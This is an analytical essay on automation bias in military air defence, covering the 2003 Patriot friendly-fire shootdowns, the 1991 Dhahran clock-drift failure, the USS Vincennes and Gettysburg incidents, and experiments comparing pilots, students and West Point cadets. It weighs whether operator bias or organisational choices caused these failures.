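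The board's argument has some support. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the southern battery's restraint suggests that useful evidence existed somewhere in the system. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports a finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though Central Command's public summary did not explain how.

But the director would have had to realise within seconds that his order had fired missiles, that the track was false and that a friendly jet was in danger. Every report reaching him indicated a real attack. The southern battery had examined its data before launching, when it had more time and no missile was apparently aimed at it, so its success does not show that he could have done the same with interceptors already in the air. Hawley's objection is persuasive on the public evidence. It would be weaker if the classified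 reports showed that someone had warned the director or that his display had shown a clear sign of the error.

The recommendation does not seem to have led to punishment. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Central Command had also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined none of its members.

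### From too much trust to too little

The day after the second loss, Riggs's sources say, the display at the battery that had fired on the F/A-18 showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Holding fire was right on this occasion, but it would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

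The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, went further and barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get such permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the loss of trust as even more catastrophic than the shootdowns (CNAS, 2026). That overstates what happened in 2003, since Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. If it had, the restriction could have led to many deaths.

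A more recent Army manual, quoted by Brookings, requires operators to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Operators may still choose automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically do. The rule depends on Patriot classifying targets correctly, so it would not by itself have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, which the soldiers' displays showed as missiles.

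## Why did military organisations miss or set aside earlier warnings?

Well before 2003, the Army had evidence from operational tests that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. In these tests, soldiers try out equipment in conditions close to those in the field. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that nobody corrected this fault or included it in operators' training. Years after the tests, a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado because of the same error, which they had about a minute to recognise.

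### Patriot's warnings, 1984 to 2002

While Patriot was still in development, some in the Army wanted automatic to be its normal operating mode. The development studies, which Hawley worked on, supported not using it as the normal mode against aircraft. The Army's initial guidance against automatic mode was consistent with this.

Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. After crews used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, anecdotal reports emerged of friendly-fire "close calls", which Hawley attributes to classification and identification errors in that mode. But nobody had died, and the Army paid more attention to Patriot's apparent success.

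In 1992, Hawley urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, and "got nowhere". He wrote his paper on the risks to focus those discussions. The paper stayed unpublished, his project ended that year, and he moved to other work. The Army later reduced both its crews' experience and their training.

Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002. The stated reason was that crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. That is true, but it justifies automatic engagement only if the classification is right, and the tests had put that in doubt.

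Hawley accused the Army's board of hindsight bias, and the same objection applies to this history. Armies receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and after an accident people remember the one that came true. The 1992 paper applied general research on automation to air defence, so a busy official could have thought it too abstract to act on. The failure to act on the test results is harder to excuse, because they showed a specific fault in one system, and telling trainees about it would have been easy.

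### The Army Research Laboratory's causal model

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the laboratory for help. He already had reports on the two shootdowns. He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Besides reviewing the shootdowns, Hawley's team watched crews train. The model that Hawley published in 2007 has these links:

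1. Undisciplined automation, or "abuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's scheme: Designers paid little attention to what tasks they were leaving to the operators, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.
2. Unacknowledged faults: Tests showed that Patriot misclassified targets. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and the information did not reach training or tactical procedures.
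3. A culture of trust: After 1991, the branch's norm became "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."
4. Rote drills: Crews learned to fight air battles in much the same way as they learned to set up the equipment. Their evaluators tested the same routines, so crews who performed them well believed they were ready for combat.
5. Inexperienced crews: The Army routinely put inexperienced people in key positions in both the batteries and the battalion command centres.
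6. Automation bias: The first five links set the stage for operators to over-rely on the system.

The second link matters most for detection. Crews can judge when to trust a system only if they know where it is weak, but Patriot's users believed it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Even a conscientious operator with that belief has little reason to check a missile symbol. The Army's board put more weight on the fourth link, calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

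Hawley describes the model as a broad, conceptual explanation. It does not indicate how much each link contributed, and his team worked backwards from two shootdowns without comparing the crews involved with better-trained ones. He had also predicted trouble in 1992, so he was not a neutral judge. However, several links concern facts that others could check, such as the content of training. The Defense Science Board soon made similar recommendations, though it was studying the same war.

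### The same errors in the PDB-6 test

Stronger support came from Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software release intended to fix many of the problems seen in 2003. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for its operational test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were "still all-too-frequent".

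Crews still made similar mistakes three years after the shootdowns, even though the Army had updated the software. This is evidence against blaming the 2003 shootdowns on a few careless operators. It does not show whether design or training was the bigger problem, because testers cannot easily separate the effects of a bad system from those of a badly prepared crew. In this test, they often changed events to suit what the crews could manage. Congressional auditors call this a "hollow test", meaning one that meets the testing requirement but gives the Army little useful information.

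The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. If a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to submit a plan to fix it, and the evaluators tracked progress. If it exposed a training fault, however, the evaluators believed they could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to reply. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to approve the release on the promise of later fixes, and the request for release barely addressed the human problems.

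A Patriot official asked the team how 20 years of human-factors reviews had missed these problems. The team reread the old reports and found that reviewers had concentrated on controls, displays and symbols and relied heavily on questionnaires, even as the operator's job changed from controlling the system to supervising it. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, the usual response was to call them isolated training issues that could be fixed later, but most were never fixed.

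The training problem continued after PDB-6. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley quotes the Pentagon's testing director, who said after the latest Patriot test that operating the system required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". Operators need several years of full-time work to reach even a basic professional level, and the Army tended to move them on sooner. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. By then the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had changed some of its training and procedures, so it was responding slowly to a problem it already knew about.

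### Dhahran, 1991: a clock that drifted

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit defending the nearby air base, did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, traces the failure to the way the computer calculated time.

When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next and looked only there, in an area called the range gate. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud. The prediction depended on the time since the system was switched on, which an internal clock counted in tenths of a second. But one tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimals. The computer stored only 24 binary digits of the value, so it lost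 about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick.

After 100 hours, the error had grown as follows:

- Number of ticks: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Error in the time: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds
- Shift in the range gate: 0.343 seconds × 2,000 metres per second ≈ 687 metres

The speed of 2,000 metres per second follows from GAO's distances and is somewhat higher than the approximate Scud speed GAO gives, 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second).

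| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so without anyone at the battery knowing, it had been unable to track Scuds for over three days.

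People elsewhere knew about the fault. GAO gives these dates:

- 11 February: The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing that the gate shifts by 20% after eight hours.
- 16 February: The office releases corrected software.
- 21 February: It warns users that "very long run times" can shift the gate, without saying how long that is.
- 25 February: The Scud hits the barracks.
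- 26 February: The corrected software reaches Dhahran.

The gate shifted by 20% in eight hours, or 2.5% an hour, so it would shift by 50% in 20 hours. Army officials could easily have calculated this missing number, but they did not because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf the batteries did not move. Switching the system off and on reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing so every eight hours would have taken Alpha Battery less than five minutes a day.

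The Patriot project office knew about the fault but not how long batteries were running, and the crew had no figure against which to compare their own battery's running time. The crew did not show automation bias, since they did not follow bad advice in the face of better evidence. GAO describes nothing on their displays that would have revealed the drift. American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and their data exposed the fault.

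### Does the fault lie in how armies buy software?

Ding, a political scientist, uses Dhahran to argue that many military accidents begin in procurement. The two established theories of such accidents focus on systems already in service. According to normal accidents theory, failures are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact quickly and closely. The rival theory is that "high-reliability organisations", with experienced staff and a habit of learning from mistakes, can prevent them.

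Ding examines an earlier stage, "waterfall" development, in which a contractor sets a system's requirements, then designs, builds and tests it in a fixed order. Soldiers first use the system near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

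This helps explain why the identification problems of 2003 had not been corrected, even though they were already familiar from training exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that they had never received enough support to be fixed properly. It is easy to postpone fixing a fault that is discovered after the design is settled and that operators can supposedly work around.

Ding's explanation fits Dhahran less well. Closer contact with users would have corrected the project office's assumption about running times, as he argues. But GAO's account suggests that the Army could also have prevented the failure by improving its own culture and structure, which Ding denies. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have been enough, without new software. The project office was also fairly quick for one using waterfall development. It modified Patriot's software six times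 during the conflict and released the correction for this fault within five days. Arranging wartime transport then delayed its delivery.

Ding's broader case rests on one success and three accidents: the Patriot shootdowns, the 1988 USS Vincennes incident, and the 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain, whose touch-screen steering confused its crew. The success came during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when developers repaired a flight-scheduling program within 12 hours with help from users. But scheduling flights is very different from identifying a missile in seconds. And because the US military typically uses the waterfall method, most of its software accidents would involve waterfall software even if the method did no harm. Ding's cases show how procurement can contribute to accidents, but they don't establish how often it does.

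### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system, like the Army's Patriot, can identify radar tracks automatically and has an automatic firing mode. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army taught its operators to favour the machine, while the Navy favoured human judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned them that IFF might be malfunctioning.

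The Navy made different choices with much the same functions, so the technology alone does not explain over-reliance on Patriot. The comparison does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, because Kahn and colleagues do not compare error rates, and a cruiser has room for more people to work on a problem than Patriot's two-seat cabin.

The Navy's manual warned that IFF could fail, but it also said that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor following this rule would treat a missing reply as grounds to fire, even knowing that IFF may be broken. The Tornado's crew died because a Patriot battery treated a missing reply in much the same way.

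### USS Vincennes: the reverse error

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship, one of the first with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian boats at the time. The official investigation found that Aegis data had accurately shown the aircraft climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

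Here the system's data were correct and the crew acted against them, the reverse of what happened with Patriot. Algorithm aversion is not quite the right term, because there is little sign that the crew saw the correct altitude and chose to disbelieve it. Ding discusses other explanations. Official investigators thought that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the evidence to fit. Later writers put more blame on the displays, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In the middle of a battle, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding an indicator.

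According to one reconstruction, Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. A sailor who looked up the old number would have received a correct reading for the wrong aircraft, showing a descent. If so, the crew trusted the computer rather than going against it, and did not know that the number now referred to a different aircraft.

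The Navy had reason to doubt its preparation for incidents like the Vincennes shootdown. Congressional auditors began examining Aegis tests in September 1987 and finished their interviews four months before the shootdown. They found that test threats came from predictable directions and that crews could often tell when one was about to begin. Because the auditors gathered this evidence beforehand, it is less open to hindsight bias than most criticisms of the Vincennes.

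Reviewers of the Patriot system could also have learned from the case. Human-factors researchers discussed it widely, but Hawley's team found no mention of it in two decades of Patriot reviews.

### USS Gettysburg: known faults and an unprepared crew

The Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18 in December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues described the Navy's preference for human judgement. This time the error was closer to Patriot's. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They blamed the captain most.

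There is a good case for automation bias. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet.

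But the crew's other sources of information were impaired that night. TWZ reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored that coverage only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. The crew also had little practice with the rest of the group, since they had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. Marine Corps Times reports that one official told investigators the group's joint training before deployment had left no time to retry what did not work.

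The IFF software problem extended well beyond one ship; a Navy officer told reporters it was "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing defects in Aegis. If each crew had treated its faulty IFF as a minor problem on its own ship, nobody would have seen the pattern. Public accounts do not show when the Navy first understood how widespread the problem was.

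The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from its equipment and proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". His account resembles the Army laboratory's model in that commanders who do not know about a weakness cannot prompt their crews to look for it.

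But the faulty software cannot be the whole explanation. More than 30 Navy warships fought around the Red Sea, and the Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down an American jet. Something specific to this ship, its crew or that night also contributed to the shootdown. Heavy redactions hide how the Navy weighed these possibilities.

### Operator bias or organisational choice?

Part of the difficulty in choosing between these explanations is that their effects multiply. If N is the number of friendly aircraft a system tracks, m the share it misclassifies as threats, and c the share of those errors the crew catches in time, then:

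Mistaken engagements = N × m × (1 − c)

Suppose a system tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and misclassifies one in 1,000, making ten errors. A crew that catches 90% of them will fire on one friendly aircraft, while a crew that catches 50% will fire on five. Automation bias lowers the share of errors a crew catches, but so do short training, inexperienced colleagues and too little time, which commanders control. Designers largely determine how often the system misclassifies aircraft. An investigator who looks only at the last step will always find an operator who failed to catch the error.

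Official investigations tend to focus on the people operating the system. By Ding's count, the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the Aegis contractor. He suggests that military investigators are reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials. Researchers such as Hawley and Ding tend instead to search the years before an accident for bad decisions, and any large programme will have some.

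On balance, the military cases suggest that organisational choices were the main cause. At Dhahran, the crew had no realistic chance of discovering the fault. In the PDB-6 test, similar errors recurred even after two fatal shootdowns had given the Army strong reason to prevent them. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted the system partly because the Army had taught them to.

Operator bias still matters because organisations are not its only source. In the life-support experiment, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite instructions to check, although they were not part of a military culture. Crews may also differ, as the southern Patriot battery's restraint in 2003 suggests. Better management would therefore reduce these accidents but probably not eliminate them.

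More recent cases cannot yet settle the question. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, during Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. The US military is still investigating the F-16's loss and has not said whether an automated system misidentified it.

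## Are trained pilots and soldiers less prone to automation bias?

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students with a few hours' practice and nothing at stake. Professional crews have long training and may die if they miss a failure, but experiments on pilots provide little evidence that this makes them check automated systems more carefully. An experiment comparing future army officers with civilians had more encouraging results, but it tested something narrower than the lapses behind the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns.

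### Professional pilots

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias for NASA. In one simulator experiment, they and their colleagues had professional pilots fly a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Sometimes the automation failed without warning, and pilots could notice only by comparing it with other displays. Once, a message reported an engine fire while the engine's other instruments looked normal.

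Pilots missed failures that triggered no alert, and they shut down a healthy engine in response to a false fire message. Afterwards they said that such a message alone would not establish that there was a fire, so they knew the right rule but did not apply it in the cockpit. Shutting the engine down was a defensible precaution, since ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft and an airliner can land with one engine out. An air-defence crew watching a missile symbol come towards them faces a similar choice, but firing as a precaution may kill someone if the symbol is wrong.

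Some pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. This is a problem for accident investigators, because an operator who honestly reports having confirmed a warning may not have done so. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty, who testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C, could have made the same mistake.

The researchers also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel responsible.

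Experience does not clearly protect pilots either. In related research, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged. This is consistent with pilots checking automation less after years of it working well, but pilots with more flying hours also tend to be older and may have trained on different aircraft.

Medicine offers a clearer test of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

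| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced mammogram readers did better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Their experience seems to have helped because they could form their own judgement and compare it with the machine's. Pilots may not gain that ability from hours spent with a reliable autopilot. A soldier's years of service could also help or harm, depending on whether the soldier spent them identifying aircraft or watching a system do it.

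### Students with an aid, alone and in pairs

The pilot experiment had no comparison group of non-pilots, so it cannot show whether training reduced the bias. It also does not show how many events the pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka addressed this second question in *Automation*, a report to NASA, by testing 80 undergraduates, half with an automated aid and half without. All of them tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The aid announced events and told students what to do. Skitka's team warned the students who had it that it could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

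The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to report six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events (41%), while those without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). The events were therefore easy to notice, and having the aid led students to miss them. The wrong instructions caused more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%), although an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted each one.

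Despite this, the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If each mistake on those 12 events had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid. The ratio could easily be higher in air defence, but a fielded system should also fail much less often than 12 times in 100.

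The students who made the most errors tended to believe that following the aid made them more accurate and that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. The first belief was correct on average, so it is hard to argue people out of it.

A Patriot cabin has two operators and an airliner has two pilots, so Skitka's team also tested whether a partner helps. They tested 48 students alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped monitor the displays and worked through a sheet of multiplication problems. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

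If two people each missed 31% of silent events independently, both would miss the same one only about 10% of the time, but the pairs showed no such benefit. The co-pilot's sums may have taken attention away from monitoring, or each partner may have relied on the other, which psychologists call social loafing. A parallel study found the same errors in professional two-pilot crews, although it did not test pilots working alone for comparison. Two people reading the same display are a weak safeguard, as were the two Patriot batteries that both reported the same false missile in 2003.

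### Military decision aids

Experiments with military tasks have mostly tested which kinds of aid cause trouble. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, worked on aids for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, where the operator must quickly decide which missile can reach a new target and what diverting it would leave uncovered. She warned against high levels of automation for time-critical military decisions, because conditions change too much for any aid to be perfectly reliable.

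In 2007 Ericka Rovira and colleagues tested 18 people in a simulated command post, who had to choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some versions of the aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a decision. Reliable help of either kind made people faster. When the more reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell further if it had been recommending decisions. Someone who receives a sorted list still has to choose, and may notice a bad entry while doing so. When the aid was less reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy for both kinds of help.

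Riflemen face the identification problem in its simplest form. A combat identification aid sends a signal to the person in the soldier's sights, and a friend's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. How much weight that answer deserves depends on who is nearby as well as on the equipment. Suppose that one friend in ten has a broken transponder:

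- If half of the people a soldier meets are friends, an "unknown" has a 9% chance of being one (0.05 / 0.55).
- If 80% are friends, the chance is 29% (0.08 / 0.28).

A soldier who learns to treat "unknown" as "enemy" in the first setting will be about three times as likely to shoot a friend when acting on the same signal in the second. In an experiment with 24 people, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands varied the reliability of such an aid and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their reliance on the aid more appropriately than those who had to work out its reliability themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced much the same difficulty with a missing IFF reply.

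These experiments used military tasks but did not compare soldiers with civilians, so they are better evidence about the design of aids than about whether military training reduces automation bias.

### Tired operators

Military crews often work at night on little sleep. In one experiment, sleep-deprived people were less likely to accept a machine's wrong diagnosis than people working during the day, although tiredness might be expected to make them rely on the machine more. Thirty-two engineering students used the life-support simulation described earlier in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses and then, near the end of the second session, a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at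 night.

Students also checked more at night, opening 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day. They seem to have known they were tired and made up for it. But the extra care made the work feel like more of an effort and slowed their responses on a secondary task. Those with the most automated aid also had more difficulty at night when they had to work without it again.

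Incomplete checking explains more of the errors in this experiment than in the earlier one with 56 students, where most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading. Here, the seven students who accepted it during the day had opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings, and the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

The experiment suggests that susceptibility to automation bias is not a fixed trait, since similar people with the same training and the same aid behaved very differently depending on how tired they were. It does not establish that tired crews are safer. The students lost one night's sleep, had a fairly light workload and could go home afterwards. A crew that has been short of sleep for weeks may not notice its fatigue, or may have no effort to spare.

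### The West Point experiment

The most direct comparison of military and civilian participants is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the same task that about 9,000 adults in nine countries had already done in a public survey. To match the cadets, they selected the 702 survey respondents who had attended university and were no older than 25.

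Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant did five practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback on every answer.
2. They then identified ten more aircraft, five easy and five hard, with seven or ten seconds for each.
3. After most first answers, an adviser gave an opinion. At random, the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong, also at random.
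4. The participant could keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine there was no advice and no chance to change.

In the hard rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not always work out the answer. The main analysis therefore used only easy rounds with advice from an AI. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The difference is statistically significant, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

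These percentages make wrong advice look less persuasive than it was, because the denominators seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four conditions out of nine, 236 cadets should produce about 524 AI-advised rounds, and 702 civilians about 1,560. Those numbers are close to the totals of 516 and 1,592. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, when nobody could make a commission error. Leaving them out roughly doubles both rates:

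- Cadets: 20 / 258 ≈ 7.8%
- Civilians: 143 / 796 ≈ 18.0%

This is why the study's regression, a statistical model, gives higher figures. It used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about AI. It predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap. A cadet's adjusted odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of a civilian's.

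| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share of wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The last row of the table shows the study's measure of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less of it than civilians, but the levels in the two groups were almost identical. Aversion appeared to be far more common than automation bias in both groups, so a military that worried only about over-reliance may be neglecting the bigger problem.

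The figures probably overstate how often the cadets rejected correct advice. Their 44.4% is 229 rounds, out of roughly 258 in which the AI was right, which would mean they did so almost nine times in ten. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in many of those rounds they had probably already given the right answer and the AI agreed with them. The study seems to have counted them as averse for keeping that answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

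A better measure of aversion would include only people whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice from the AI. Suppose 100 people receive correct advice, 77 were already right, and 12 of the other 23 change their answers. The study's method would count 88 as averse, but only 11 rejected a correction. Since cadets seem to have been right more often at the start, this measure might show less aversion among them than among civilians, as Kahn and colleagues predicted, but the published totals are not detailed enough to tell.

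Neither cadets nor civilians accepted more advice from a human analyst than from an AI. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, and civilians did so 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. People who distrust machines in particular should accept more advice from a human, so much of what the study calls algorithm aversion may be a general reluctance to change one's mind.

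Algorithm aversion is also hard to establish in real operations. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, writing that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation supports a weaker claim, that the system's altitude data were correct.

### Why might the cadets have done better?

The simplest explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. Civilians scored 52% in practice, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a stranger's, so changing it is not clearly bias. A cadet who has matched the wings and tail correctly has good reason to keep their answer. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so some of the difference in skill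 could have survived the adjustment.

Kahn and colleagues prefer an explanation based on training. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology, decision-making and the responsible use of AI. This explanation fits well with the finding that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested but in only 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Considering how well a system has been tested is part of calibrated trust.

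In this experiment, though, the description was misleading. Both kinds of adviser were right only half the time, so the cadets gave one kind extra credit it did not deserve. They could not have known, because the main rounds gave no feedback. A real crew can face the same difficulty when it has to rely on a test report, as Patriot crews did when test results never reached their training.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to military training. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadets' in May 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's fluent mistakes familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is reasonable for participants' first answer, but less so for their decision to trust an AI's advice. The cadets were all at one American academy, whereas the civilians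 came from nine countries, and 28% of the cadets were women compared with 57% of the civilians. The cadets had also volunteered, for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Conscientious cadets may have been more likely to take part.

Cadets also may not represent serving operators well. They averaged almost 23 years old, had not yet been commissioned as officers and faced no danger during a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Training that stresses speed and trust in the system, as the Patriot crews' did, could make soldiers more biased than civilians. The West Point result is not evidence against this, because it concerns a different kind of training.

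The largest difference between the experiment and the accidents is that the experiment's adviser never had a long run of good performance. It was wrong half the time over ten rounds, so nobody had time to become complacent. Participants also had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, so they had to look at the aircraft, whereas a Patriot operator sees the system's label first and may never form an independent opinion. The experiment also couldn't detect omission errors, because participants could reconsider only after an adviser had spoken. It therefore tested whether people would abandon a judgement they had just made, but not whether they would notice that a trusted system had stopped working.

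### Does knowing about AI help?

The public survey, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase automation bias. Across the full sample, people with the least background in AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

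The cadets started further along this curve. About 14% answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.28% of the public. Yet in the West Point regression, background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. The two results are compatible, because the regression tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve that rises and then flattens or falls. Knowing how AI works may also matter less than knowing the task, such as what a friendly aircraft looks like on radar.

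Serving officers appear to have mixed views. In 2025 Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in the US military, a survey in which people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Kahn and colleagues interpret this study and his earlier research on cadets as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how it should be used and overseen. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's useful applications but also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas many more civilians agreed than disagreed.

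In the West Point regression, beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice any better than background knowledge did. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also had sensible views about fire warnings.

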